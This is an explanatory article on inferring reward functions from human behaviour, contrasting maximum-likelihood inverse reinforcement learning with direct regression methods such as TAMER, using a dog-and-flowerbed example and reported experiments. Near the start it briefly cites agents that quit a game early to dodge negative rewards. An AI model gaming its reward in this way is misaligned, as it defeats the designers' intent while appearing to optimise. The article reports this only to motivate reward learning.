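# Inferring a reward function through the policy it induces, and how this differs from direct reward regression

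## Rewards, policies and the signals people give

Reward learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program works out what a person wants from what that person does, praises or chooses. It builds on reinforcement learning, where a program (the learner, or agent) takes actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and changes its behaviour to collect more reward. An engineer usually writes the rule that produces those numbers, but for many tasks this is hard to do well. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) asks what rule would suit a household robot or a car in a busy city, and describes cases in which a sensible-looking rule failed, such as agents that left a game early to avoid negative rewards. In reward learning, the learner instead infers the rule from a person's teaching.

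A learner can interpret a reward in two ways. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) introduces a series of experiments with simulated dogs using the example of an owner who wants Fido to walk up the path and into the house without trampling the flowerbeds. The owner gives Fido a biscuit whenever he moves along the path towards the door. Fido could treat the biscuit as a measure of the step's value and conclude that the step is worth one biscuit. Or he could take it to mean that the step was the right thing to do at that spot, and infer what his owner must want if that step was right.

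A single choice can't show whether Fido is after biscuits or trying to do the right thing. If his owner only wants him to press a lever once, Ho and colleagues point out, he will press it either way. His motive can affect what he does once actions lead to other actions, because a step can then be right without being worth anything in itself.

Feedback such as a biscuit also tends to reach a machine as a number. In an earlier experiment, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, showed people a virtual dog stepping from one tile to the next and asked them to respond on a continuous scale. The scale ran from a mild shock through scolding, doing nothing and praise to "a few delicious treats", and the experimenters coded it from −1 to +1. These numbers look much like rewards, and the question is whether the learner should treat them as rewards.

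### A small world for the dog

The usual model of a task with several steps is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) defines an MDP with five parts: states, actions, a transition function, a reward function and a discount factor.

A state is a situation the learner can be in. Fido's world can have four: the gate, the porch, the flowerbed and the house. An action is something he can do in a state, such as taking the path from the gate. The transition function T(s′|s,a) gives the probability of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s. Fido's moves always succeed, so these probabilities are all 0 or 1. For a puppy that swerves off the path one time in ten, taking the path would lead to the porch with probability 0.9 and to the flowerbed with probability 0.1. "Markov" means that what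 happens next depends only on the present state and action, not on how the dog got there.

The reward function R(s,a) assigns a number to each action in each state. Suppose going into the house is worth 2 to the owner, stepping into the flowerbed is worth −0.5, and everything else is worth 0. These numbers describe what she wants. A biscuit is a signal she gives, not a value of R, so the learner has to assume some relation between that signal and R.

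The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. A reward one step away has weight γ, and a reward two steps away has weight γ². With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. The example uses γ = 0.5, which is lower than in most applications but keeps the arithmetic short.

A policy π(a|s) is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. An untrained Fido might have a policy of taking the path from the gate half the time and the flowerbed the other half. Given a policy, the action value Q(s,a) is the expected discounted sum of rewards after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. The state value V(s) is the average of those action values, weighted by how often the policy picks each action:

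Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ T(s′|s,a) V(s′)

V(s) = Σ_a π(a|s) Q(s,a)

The easiest way to find the numbers is to start at the house and work backwards. These are the numbers for a dog that does the best thing at every later step.

| State | Action | Reward now | Next state | Action value Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Porch | Go in | 2 | House (end) | 2 |
| Porch | Turn back | 0 | Gate | 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 |
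| Flowerbed | Step out | 0 | Porch | 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1 |
| Gate | Take the path | 0 | Porch | 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1 |
| Gate | Cross the flowerbed | −0.5 | Flowerbed | −0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0 |

At the gate, taking the path is the right action, but its reward is 0. Its value of 1 comes entirely from the house at the far end. So an owner who gives Fido a biscuit for setting off along the path is praising an action that has value but no reward of its own.

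The advantage of an action, Q(s,a) − V(s), is how much better or worse it is than the policy's average in that state. If Fido chooses between the path and the flowerbed by coin toss at the gate and behaves perfectly afterwards, V at the gate is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, so the path has an advantage of +0.5 and the flowerbed −0.5. Once he has learned to take the path every time, V rises to 1. The path's advantage is now 0 and the flowerbed's is −1, although neither action value has changed. MacGlashan and colleagues prove that, in general, an action's advantage shrinks to zero as a learner comes to adopt it.

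In reward learning, the learner has this table without the reward column, and therefore without the last column. Researchers write this incomplete problem as MDP\R, an MDP minus its reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) explains in detail how the same vocabulary applies to language models. The state is the text so far, an action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), the transition appends that token to the text, and the reward is again missing. With a discount factor of γ = 1, a correct answer of 300,000 tokens is as good as a correct answer of 300, while with a smaller γ the shorter answer is better.

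### Choosing well, but not always

A perfectly rational dog would take the path every time, since 1 is more than 0. Real dogs slip, and so do their owners, and a learner that expects perfection cannot make sense of a slip. The standard repair is the softmax policy, also called Boltzmann-rational, which picks each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value:

π(a|s) = exp(βQ(s,a)) / Σ_b exp(βQ(s,b))

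The sum in the denominator runs over all the actions b available in that state. The number β, the rationality parameter, sets how reliably the better option wins. At the gate the two action values are 1 and 0:

- With β = 0 both exponentials equal 1, and the dog takes the path 50% of the time.
- With β = 1 they are 2.718 and 1, which makes the path's share 2.718/3.718, or 73.1%.
- With β = 5 they are 148.4 and 1, and the path's share is 99.3%.

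Only the gap between the values matters, so adding 10 to both does not change the percentages. But doubling all the rewards does, and it has the same effect on these choices as doubling β. The formula also makes mistakes that lose a lot of value rarer than mistakes that lose little, which a flat error rate of, say, one in ten would not do.

Two different sets of assumptions about how people choose lead to the softmax formula. Kaufmann and colleagues describe a chooser who sees the value of each option with some random error and picks whichever looks best. If the errors follow a particular bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution, the choices follow the softmax exactly. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, assume only that a person's choices fall, on average, within some margin of the best. They show that the softmax is the maximum-entropy distribution under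 this assumption, meaning the one that assumes least beyond it. A wider margin means a smaller β.

Neither derivation shows that people really choose like this, and the softmax has a well-known oddity. With β = 1, adding a second flowerbed, identical to the first, on the other side of the gate lowers the path's share from 73.1% to 2.718/4.718, or 57.6%, although nothing about the dog or the path has changed. In one of the proposed fixes, described by Kaufmann and colleagues, the person first chooses a kind of behaviour and then one instance of it. The plain softmax is still in common use. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026), for example, applies it to demonstrations in exactly the form above.

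### Working back from choices to causes

The softmax maps values to choice probabilities. A learner uses likelihood to infer values from choices. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability it assigns to the observed data.

Suppose the owner walks the route ten times herself to show how it goes. At the gate she takes the path nine times and once, perhaps distracted, cuts through the flowerbed. If she takes the path with probability p on each walk, independently of the others, the probability of her ten choices in the order she made them is p⁹(1 − p). Each value of β supplies a p:

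| Hypothesis | Probability of the path, p | Likelihood of the ten choices |
|---|---|---|
| β = 0 | 0.500 | 0.0010 |
| β = 1 | 0.731 | 0.0160 |
| β = 5 | 0.993 | 0.0063 |

The middle hypothesis fits the ten choices best. β = 5 predicts the nine good choices almost perfectly, but it fits worse overall because it gives the one slip a probability of only 0.7%.

Maximum likelihood means picking the hypothesis with the highest likelihood. Here that is p = 0.9, the proportion she showed, with a likelihood of 0.0387. In practice people maximise the logarithm, 9 log p + log(1 − p), because it peaks at the same p and turns a long product of small numbers into a sum.

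The learner can instead fix β at 1 and infer the reward for entering the flowerbed. The softmax gives the path a probability of 0.9 when the path's value exceeds the flowerbed route's by log 9, about 2.2. With the house still worth 2, the path is worth 1, so the flowerbed route must be worth about −1.2. The house further on adds 0.5 to that route's value, so the reward for stepping into the flowerbed must be about −1.7. From ten choices at a gate, the learner has estimated how much the owner minds about her flowers, though she never stated a number. The estimate depends on the β that the learner assumed.

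A high likelihood does not make a hypothesis probable. That also depends on how plausible it was beforehand, and Bayesian methods add that ingredient.

### What the teacher does, and what the learner fits

Walking the route is only one way to teach. Three kinds of signal bear on Fido's biscuit and its relatives:

- In a demonstration, the person performs the task and the learner records which action she took in each state.
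- In evaluative feedback, the person watches the learner act and responds with praise, punishment or a rating.
- In a comparison, the person looks at two behaviours, such as two walks to the house or two answers from a chatbot, and picks the better one.

Jeon and colleagues also discuss physical corrections, spoken instructions and switching a robot off, and they treat every signal as a choice from a set of options. The options in a comparison are the two behaviours shown, while those in a demonstration are all the walks the owner could have taken, which the learner has to guess because nobody lists them.

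The signals differ in how hard they are to give and how much of the reward function they cover. Demonstrations can be slow and difficult to give, as *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) notes, and Sun and van der Schaar observe that people are often better at choosing between two responses than at writing one. Baur and colleagues point out that a demonstration constrains the reward only along the route the expert took. For example, an owner who never goes near the pond has given no direct evidence about how rewarding a walk beside it would be.

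The learner has to produce a reward function from a set of such signals, and it can use either of two objectives to do so.

The policy-likelihood objective is to choose the reward function under which the teacher's signals are most probable, where that probability comes from the policy that the reward function induces. Write zᵢ for the teacher's i-th signal, sᵢ for the state it concerns, and π_R for the softmax policy computed from the action values of a candidate reward R. The learner then looks for

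R̂ = argmax over R of Σᵢ log P(zᵢ | sᵢ, π_R)

For a demonstration, the signal is the action itself, so its probability is π_R(aᵢ|sᵢ). Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011) present this case as maximum likelihood inverse reinforcement learning in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, and search for the best reward by gradient ascent. For praise or punishment, the learner also needs a teacher model, which is an assumption about how likely the person is to praise an action when she wants a given policy.

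Direct reward regression is to choose the reward function whose values lie closest to the numbers the teacher gave. With fᵢ for the feedback on action aᵢ in state sᵢ, the learner looks for

R̂ = argmin over R of Σᵢ (fᵢ − R(sᵢ,aᵢ))²

The best-known method of this type is TAMER, which Knox and Stone describe in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (2009). TAMER uses ordinary supervised learning to fit a model, Ĥ, to the trainer's own feedback function, H. Knox and Stone do not treat H as the reward of an MDP. Their learner takes the action with the highest predicted feedback and does not add predicted feedback from later steps. The fit uses neither a policy nor action values.

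## Choosing the reward whose policy best explains the teacher's choices

In the ten-walks example, the learner could use a logarithm to solve for the one unknown, the owner's dislike of trampled flowers. A real task has many states and several unknowns that interact, so the learner needs a search procedure. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues propose a simple one called maximum likelihood inverse reinforcement learning (MLIRL). Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) gets its name because it infers a reward from behaviour, the reverse of ordinary reinforcement learning.

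### From weights to a likelihood

A designer first describes each action in each state by a short list of numbers called features, written φ(s,a). The reward is a weighted sum of them:

R(s,a) = θ · φ(s,a) = θ₁φ₁(s,a) + θ₂φ₂(s,a) + …

For Fido, φ₁ could be 1 for going into the house and 0 otherwise, and φ₂ could be 1 for stepping into the flowerbed and 0 otherwise. The weights θ = (2, −0.5) reproduce his owner's reward function. The learner knows the features, the transition function and the discount factor, and must find θ. *Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Vroman, 2014), a doctoral thesis that extends the 2011 paper, notes that sharing weights between states helps in places the expert never visited. For example, a weight learned at one flowerbed applies to all of them.

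Each round of MLIRL goes as follows:

1. Compute the rewards from the current weights.
2. Compute the action values by value iteration, which means starting from a rough guess and repeatedly recalculating each Q(s,a) from the values of the states it leads to.
3. Turn the action values into a softmax policy.
4. Add up log π(a|s) over all the teacher's choices to get the log-likelihood of θ.
5. Change θ a little in the direction that raises the log-likelihood fastest, and go back to step 1.

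Value iteration usually gives a state the value of its best action. MLIRL instead gives it the average of the action values, weighted by their softmax probabilities. At Fido's gate, where the path is worth 1 and the flowerbed route 0, the maximum is 1 and the weighted average with β = 1 is 0.731. MLIRL uses the average because gradient ascent needs a derivative. The maximum has a corner wherever two actions tie, because a tiny change in θ switches the best action, but the average is smooth everywhere. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues ran 100 sweeps of value iteration with β = 0.5. They left open whether the values converge as the number of sweeps grows, though a fixed number of sweeps always gives a definite result.

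### Which way to move the weights

The log-probability of a single choice is

log π(a|s) = βQ(s,a) − log Σ_b exp(βQ(s,b))

The derivative of the last term is an average of β∇Q(s,b), weighted by the policy's own probabilities. So

∇ log π(a|s) = β ( ∇Q(s,a) − Σ_b π(b|s) ∇Q(s,b) )

Here ∇Q(s,a) is how much the action's value rises per unit increase in each weight. An update moves θ towards weights that raise the value of the teacher's action more than they raise the average.

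The ten walks make a small test. Suppose again that β = 1, that the house is worth 2, and that Fido does the best thing at every step after the gate. Let θ be the weight on the flowerbed. It adds one for one to the value of the flowerbed route and leaves the path alone. If the current policy enters the flowerbed with probability p, each of the nine path choices contributes −p to the gradient and the one slip contributes 1 − p, for a total of 1 − 10p. With a step size of 0.5, the search runs like this:

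| Update | θ | p | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −0.50 | 0.269 | −1.69 |
| 1 | −1.34 | 0.136 | −0.36 |
| 2 | −1.53 | 0.116 | −0.16 |
| Limit | −1.70 | 0.100 | 0 |

The weights stop changing when the policy enters the flowerbed as often as the owner did. The result is −1.7, the same value calculated earlier with the logarithm.

If she had taken the path all ten times, the gradient would be −10p, which never reaches zero, so θ would keep falling. When a teacher makes no mistakes, the weights grow in magnitude without limit. MLIRL stops after a set number of updates, so this does no harm in practice. Ratia, Montesano and Martinez-Cantin (2012), in *On the Performance of Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead require the weights to be non-negative and to sum to 1.

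The gradient has a simple meaning when each decision stands alone, either because the task ends after one action or because γ = 0. The action value is then just the reward, θ · φ(s,a), and its gradient is φ(s,a). Setting the total gradient to zero gives

Σᵢ φ(sᵢ,aᵢ) = Σᵢ Σ_b π(b|sᵢ) φ(sᵢ,b)

Under the best-fitting reward, the features the policy would collect on average equal those the teacher collected in the same states.

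In longer tasks, ∇Q also depends on later steps. Ratia and colleagues use the ordinary maximum in place of MLIRL's average, which makes ∇Q the discounted total of each feature that the learner can expect after taking the action. MLIRL's average adds a term for how changing θ alters later choices. Vroman proves that the expected gradient is zero when the policy is the one that generated the demonstrations, because the probabilities in each state sum to 1 whatever the weights are. The true reward is therefore a stationary point of the search, though the proof does not show that it is the only one.

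### One path past the puddles

Babeş-Vroman and colleagues illustrate MLIRL on a 5 × 5 grid with a start, a goal and some puddles. The expert provides one path, which is among the shortest routes to the goal and avoids every puddle. The features are ground, puddle and goal. MLIRL gives the goal the highest weight, since otherwise the expert would have gone somewhere else, and it gives puddles a lower weight than ground. Under these weights the path has a probability of 0.1662.

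Many other rewards would also make this path optimal. If the reward were zero everywhere, for instance, all paths would be equally good. But the softmax policy would then choose moves at random, and with four possible moves at each step, any given eight-step path would have a probability of about 0.000015. Maximizing likelihood rules out such rewards because the teacher's path can be probable only if the other paths are improbable.

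The same logic applies to the puddles. Suppose, for illustration, that ten equally short routes lead to the goal and three of them stay dry. An expert who cares only about speed picks the observed dry route one time in ten, while an expert who also wants to avoid puddles picks it one time in three. So a low weight on puddles makes the observed route more than three times as likely.

A single dry path is weak evidence that the expert dislikes getting wet, since an expert who doesn't mind would take a dry route by chance three times in ten. With only one path, maximum likelihood readily infers a preference from such a coincidence, whereas Bayesian IRL assigns a probability to each explanation.

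### How well the recovered rewards work

For a larger test, Babeş-Vroman and colleagues compared seven algorithms on a 16 × 16 grid. They divided it into 16 square regions, each with its own feature and a random reward weight. Every move had a 30% chance of going astray. The expert followed the optimal policy for the hidden reward, for at most 60 steps per demonstration. With 30 or more demonstrations, MLIRL's policy earned more reward than those of the other six methods. Methods that gave the expert's choices a higher likelihood mostly earned more reward too, which is some support for using likelihood as the target.

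When Vroman reran the comparison with β = 0.75 and up to 1,000 updates, a method called policy matching, which had trailed MLIRL, did equally well. Policy matching also searches over rewards and plans for each one, but it minimises the squared difference between its action probabilities and the expert's. Despite the squared error, it is closer to MLIRL than to direct reward regression because it compares policies and never fits a reward to feedback. Both versions of the experiment averaged only five repetitions. The conditions were also favourable, because the learner was given a model of how moves worked and the hidden reward was in fact a weighted sum of the features.

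Ratia and colleagues found a much bigger gap between the two methods in a sailing task. The boat has to reach a goal quickly in shifting wind, and sailing straight into the wind carries a weight of −100,000. With 5,120 demonstrations, the likelihood method matched the expert's average return of −11.76. Policy matching scored between −416 and −2,035, depending on how the researchers approximated the gradient, but it still chose the expert's best action in 91% to 94% of states, against about 94% for the likelihood method. Most of the loss came from a few moves into the wind, so the share of actions a learner gets right can be a poor measure of its return.

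The highway experiment of Babeş-Vroman and colleagues tested a harder case, in which the demonstrations reflect different goals. A human driver steered a simulated car through traffic in four styles. For example, the "student" avoided collisions and the "nasty" driver hit every car, but neither minded leaving the road. The drives were unlabelled, so the learner alternated between estimating the probability that each drive belonged to each group and running MLIRL on each group, with every drive weighted by that probability. It then saw a new drive in the student's style and had to act on the student's reward.

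MLIRL and maximum-entropy IRL were best at grouping the drives. In Vroman's later version, with twelve drives of 60 steps, the policy learned with MLIRL fell 0.32 short of the student's own policy. The shortfall was 0.44 for maximum causal entropy IRL, between 1.37 and 1.78 for the other five methods, and 1.45 when one reward was fitted to all the drives. A likelihood makes the grouping easy because it already measures how well each candidate reward explains each drive.

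MLIRL can also fail if the features cannot express what the teacher wants. Vroman built a ten-state task in which only states that were both red and striped had a reward. No weighted sum of "red" and "striped" makes the right action look best, and MLIRL did worse than random choice. Vroman fixed this by adjusting each state's reward along the likelihood gradient and then fitting a regression tree to the resulting rewards. The tree learned the rule from a few demonstrations. This procedure includes a regression onto reward values, but those values come from the likelihood, not from the teacher.

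### Copying the choices without a reward

Behavioural cloning imitates the teacher without inferring a reward. It trains an ordinary classifier to predict the teacher's action from each demonstrated state. It usually maximises a log-likelihood too, Σ log π(aᵢ|sᵢ), but it searches over policies directly, without planning or a transition function.

The two approaches coincide when γ = 0. An MLIRL learner then never looks ahead, so the reward only scores the actions in each state and the learner is a classifier. In *Between Imitation and Intention Learning*, MacGlashan and Littman study the intermediate cases by varying how many steps ahead the learner plans. They gave each learner four demonstrations on a 30 × 30 grid with coloured obstacles, then tested it from two new starting points and with the goal in a new place. The table shows how many obstacles each learner hit.

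| Learner | New start A | New start B | New goal | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree (cloning) | 1 | 4 | never arrived | 0.27 s |
| IRL, no look-ahead | never arrived | never arrived | never arrived | 0.40 s |
| IRL, 1 step ahead | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0.83 s |
| IRL, 6 steps ahead | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.68 s |
| IRL, 45 steps ahead | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8.0 s |

The decision tree had learned which way to go from places like those in the demonstrations, which didn't help once the goal moved. The learner that planned 45 steps ahead had learned that blue cells are good and red ones bad, so it could work out a new route, but it took thirty times as long to train. The learners with shorter horizons also had extra features, such as the distance to the nearest cell of each colour, so look-ahead was not the only difference between the learners.

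Cloning does especially badly when demonstrations are scarce. In *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022) trained several methods on a single expert trajectory per simulated robot. On a one-legged hopper, cloning scored 20 points, their likelihood method about 3,100 and the expert about 3,600. On a humanoid, cloning scored 78, while the likelihood method and the expert both scored about 5,300. However, the likelihood method could train in the simulator as much as it needed, and cloning did not use the simulator at all.

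### A softmax over whole routes

MLIRL assumes that the teacher makes a slightly random choice at every step. Maximum-entropy IRL, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, instead assumes that the teacher chooses an entire trajectory at once, with probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward.

These assumptions can give different probabilities for the same choice. In Fido's world without discounting, with β = 1 and no turning back, the route along the path has a total reward of 2 and the route through the flowerbed 1.5. The softmax over routes and MLIRL both give the path a probability of e²/(e² + e^1.5), or 62.2%. If the flowerbed instead has two equally good exits to the porch, there are two routes through it, each with a reward of 1.5, and the softmax over routes gives the path 45.2%. MLIRL still gives 62.2%, because it averages the values of the two exits, which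 are equal, so the value of entering the flowerbed doesn't change.

A step-by-step softmax can reproduce the 45.2% if it uses a different state value, known as the soft value:

V(s) = log Σ_a exp(Q(s,a))

The soft value equals MLIRL's weighted average plus the entropy of the choice, which measures how uncertain the choice is. A flowerbed with two equally good exits therefore has a soft value log 2, or about 0.69, higher than a flowerbed with one.

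The two softmaxes coincide in general if the learner uses soft values, transitions are deterministic and there is no discounting. With soft values, the log-probability of a step is R(s,a) + V(s′) − V(s). When these are summed along a trajectory that ends in a state of value zero, the intermediate values cancel. This leaves the total reward minus the value of the starting state, which is the trajectory's log-probability under the softmax over trajectories. If transitions are random, the values don't cancel, because the action value averages over all possible next states and the trajectory contains only the one that occurred. Ziebart's later version, maximum causal entropy IRL, handles random transitions properly because it keeps the soft values and the step-by-step choices. MLIRL as Babeş-Vroman and colleagues wrote it coincides with these methods when each decision stands alone, but not in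 general.

Soft values also make it easier to search for the best reward. Zeng and colleagues prove that, for a reward that is linear in its features, maximising this likelihood is the Lagrangian dual of finding the highest-entropy policy among those that collect the same expected features as the expert. With soft values, the feature matching that MLIRL has for single decisions therefore extends to long tasks. The duality also implies that the log-likelihood is concave, so once no small change to the weights improves it, the learner has found the best weights. There is no such proof for MLIRL's weighted average, except for single decisions. If the reward is a neural network, soft values lose this guarantee too.

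### The same model in economics

Economists derived these equations in a different way in the 1980s. In a 1987 paper, John Rust modelled how the maintenance manager of a bus company decided when to replace engines, weighing the cost of a new one now against the risk of trouble later. The field that grew from such models is called dynamic discrete choice.

In these models, people do not make mistakes. Each action has a reward that the researcher can model plus a shock that only the person sees, and the person takes the action with the highest total. If the shocks follow the Gumbel distribution, the choices again look like a softmax to anyone who cannot see the shocks, this time with soft values. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates* (Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues, 2021) shows that Rust's estimation method and maximum causal entropy IRL are equivalent for linear rewards,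 including their gradients.

The equations are the same, but IRL researchers and economists interpret the teacher's behavior differently. If the owner cuts through the flowerbed once in ten walks, an IRL researcher would probably call it a slip. An economist would say she had a reason that day, perhaps a hosepipe across the path. We can't tell from the data which explanation is right, and the estimated reward is the same either way. The explanation does affect what Fido should do next, because he should avoid repeating a slip but try to learn about a good reason.

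The two fields also want the reward for different purposes. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) explains that economists mainly want to predict what people would do under untried rules. Denmark, for example, has long had very high taxes on new cars, so past data contain little information about how drivers would respond to low taxes. Gillingham and colleagues estimated what Danish drivers want from a car and used the result to simulate other tax rates. A cloned policy could not have been used for this, because it describes behaviour only under the old taxes.

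Machine-learning researchers mostly want an agent that acts well. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of comes from Google Maps, where researchers fitted a reward with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips. The resulting routes were 16% to 24% better on the researchers' measure of route quality.

### Planning less often

In all these methods, every change to the reward changes the action values, so the learner has to plan again before it can compute the next gradient. According to Rawat and Rust, one sweep of value iteration takes about |A| × |S|² operations, where |A| is the number of actions and |S| the number of states. With 4 actions and 10,000 states, that is 400 million operations per sweep. A learner may need a hundred sweeps per update and a thousand updates.

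Approximating the gradient can save time. Ratia and colleagues tried computing ∇Q as if small changes in the reward left the policy unchanged, and also looking only one step ahead. In the sailing task, 100 updates took 332 seconds with the full calculation, 53 with the first shortcut and 35 with the second, and the return was −11.76 with all three methods.

The conditional choice probability method, which the economists Hotz and Miller published in 1993, avoids most of the repeated planning. It first estimates the expert's policy directly from the data. It then assumes that the expert will follow this policy at every later step, so it needs no new plan when the reward changes. Sanghvi and colleagues measured speed-ups of 13 to 103 times over maximum causal entropy IRL. On their largest grid, training time fell from about three hours to under two minutes.

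With many demonstrations, the shortcut was as accurate as the full method. With few, it did worse in a task where three features (path, obstacle and goal) described every state. The full method needs only a measure of how often the expert met obstacles, and a few demonstrations were enough for that. The shortcut needs an estimate of what the expert would do in each state, which requires more demonstrations.

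#### One loop instead of two

Zeng and colleagues keep the planning but never finish it. Their algorithm repeats a short cycle:

1. Improve the current policy by one step under the current reward.
2. Take one trajectory from the expert's data and generate one with the current policy.
3. Raise the reward of what the expert did and lower the reward of what the policy did.

The last step follows from the exact gradient of the log-likelihood with soft values:

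∇L(θ) = E_expert[ Σ_t γᵗ ∇R(s_t,a_t) ] − E_policy[ Σ_t γᵗ ∇R(s_t,a_t) ]

The formula needs no derivative of Q, but it assumes that the policy is optimal for the current reward, which a half-improved policy is not. Zeng and colleagues therefore change the reward slowly enough for the policy to keep up. They prove that with K rounds, both the policy's error and the average squared size of the gradient shrink in proportion to 1/√K. This holds even when the reward is a neural network, although the search may then end at a local optimum.

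They also tested whether the learned reward was useful without the policy learned alongside it. They learned a reward from a simulated four-legged robot, then used it to train a robot with disabled legs, which could not use the original gait. This robot scored 188 points, against 320 for one trained on the true reward. IQ-Learn, which learns action values and then derives the reward from them, imitated experts well in several of the earlier tests but scored −1 here, which shows that a method can copy behaviour closely and still recover a reward that is useless elsewhere.

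#### Classification first, reward afterwards

*A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes an earlier method by Klein and colleagues that treats IRL as classification. A classifier predicts the expert's action using action values as its scores, so training it also yields the reward weights. The method works only for linear rewards.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) removes this restriction. Once a learner has cloned the teacher's policy π, it already has a reward function that explains the policy perfectly, R(s,a) = log π(a|s). The exponentials of these rewards are the action probabilities, which sum to 1, so the soft value of every state is log 1 = 0. Future states therefore add nothing to the value of an action, and the softmax of the rewards is the original policy. Behavioural cloning thus solves the maximum-likelihood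 problem without any planning.

This reward is valid but odd, because it reflects only that some actions are more common than others and doesn't refer to the house or the flowers. Many rewards lead to the same policy, so the learner needs an extra assumption to pick out the owner's, such as a known reward for one action in each state.

Fido's world shows how the method gets from the policy to the reward. Suppose that the owner chooses by a softmax with soft values, β = 1 and γ = 0.5. Over many walks, the learner sees her take the path 74.3% of the time at the gate and go in 78.4% of the time at the porch. It assumes that taking the path, turning back and stepping out of the flowerbed are all worth 0. The log-probability of a step is now R(s,a) + γV(s′) − V(s), and for the actions with zero reward this gives

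V(gate) = 0.5 V(porch) − log 0.743

V(porch) = 0.5 V(gate) − log 0.216

The solution is 1.42 for the gate and 2.24 for the porch. The flowerbed, one free step from the porch, is worth half as much as the porch, 1.12. The remaining rewards follow from the same formula:

R(go in) = log 0.784 + 2.24 = 2.0

R(cross the flowerbed) = log 0.257 + 1.42 − 0.5 × 1.12 = −0.5

These are the owner's true values. The learner solved two linear equations once, and never had to search for a policy.

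In large problems, a classifier estimates the policy and regression solves the equations approximately. The full method, GenPQR, also allows other assumptions, such as a known average reward in each state. An earlier method, DeepPQR, relies on frequent examples of the action with the known reward, which become less likely as the number of actions grows. In a simulation with 40 actions and 2,500 trajectories, DeepPQR's mean squared error in the reward rose above 4, while GenPQR's stayed below 0.5. When the action with the known reward was common, the difference was small (0.70 against 0.60). All these tests used synthetic data from teachers who followed a softmax, as the methods assume.

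This method also has trouble with a nearly perfect teacher. If she almost never crosses the flowerbed, the learner takes the logarithm of a probability close to zero, and a small error in the probability becomes a large error in the reward. The assumption about known rewards matters when the environment changes, as it did for the disabled robot and would for Danish car taxes, because the learner then needs the owner's actual reward. If the learner is only comparing two policies in the same environment with the same discount factor, log π(a|s) is enough.

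The newest work in this line, *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2025; revised November 2026), derives confidence intervals for quantities that depend on the hidden reward, such as how much better one policy is than another. Economists have long had such intervals for simple reward formulas, but flexible IRL methods have mostly lacked them. For the ten walks, the usual large-sample formula, which is only rough for so few choices, gives a 95% interval of about −3.8 to +0.4 around the estimate of −1.7. The interval includes zero, so ten walks with one slip are not quite enough to show that the owner minds about her flowers at all.

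## Fitting the reward directly to numerical feedback

TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement) is a regression method that needs no planning. Knox and Stone (2008) first tried it on Tetris, with people who watched the program place each piece and gave positive or negative feedback.

### How TAMER learns

Like MLIRL, TAMER describes each action by features. For Tetris, Knox and Stone took 22 measurements of the board, such as the height of each column and the number of holes, and used the changes that a placement makes in them. The predicted feedback is a weighted sum of these features, Ĥ(s,a) = w · φ(s,a). When the trainer responds with a number h, the program shifts the weights towards values that would have predicted it:

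w ← w + α (h − w · φ(s,a)) φ(s,a)

Here α is a small step size. Suppose all the weights are zero, α is 0.1, and a placement that leaves one new hole gets feedback of −1. The error is −1, so the weight on holes falls to −0.1. From then on, the program predicts slightly worse feedback for any placement that leaves a hole. At each turn, it picks the placement with the highest predicted feedback.

If the trainer does nothing, the program makes no update, because silence may only mean that the trainer has looked away or is satisfied. The program also doesn't need to try random moves. When the move with the highest predicted feedback is a bad one, the trainer keeps punishing that move until its prediction drops below another move's. This works as long as the trainer knows which moves are good.

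The update doesn't include later states, which is equivalent to using a discount factor of γ = 0. Knox and Stone assume that the trainer has already taken the long-term consequences into account, as Fido's owner does when she gives him a biscuit for setting off along the path. The fitted function is therefore closer to an action value than to a reward. In their 2009 paper, Knox and Stone add that the predictions don't have to be numerically right, as long as they rank the actions in each state in the same order as the trainer's feedback does.

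#### Which action was the feedback for?

A Tetris program places less than one piece per second, so the trainer can judge each placement before the next one. Many tasks are too fast for this. In Mountain Car, a standard test problem, a weak car has to rock back and forth between two hills to build up enough speed to climb one. The car acts about every 150 milliseconds, so it has taken several more actions by the time the trainer presses a key.

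Knox and Stone handle this by assuming a probability distribution for the trainer's delay. Each recent step gets a share of the credit equal to the probability that the feedback was meant for it. For Mountain Car, they assumed that all delays between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds were equally likely. If the key press comes just as a step ends, that step gets no credit, because nobody reacts that fast. The step before it gets 25%, and the two before that get 37.5% each. The program then compares h with the credit-weighted average of its predictions for these steps and corrects the weights as before.

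### Quick lessons in Tetris and bowling

Nine people, five with a background in AI and four with none in computer science, trained programs to play Tetris. After two practice runs, their programs cleared an average of 65.9 lines per game by the third game of the third run. The table compares this with published results for programs that learned from the game's own score.

| Method | Lines cleared at game 3 | Lines cleared at peak | Games to reach peak |
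|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 65.9 | 65.9 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration | about 0 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
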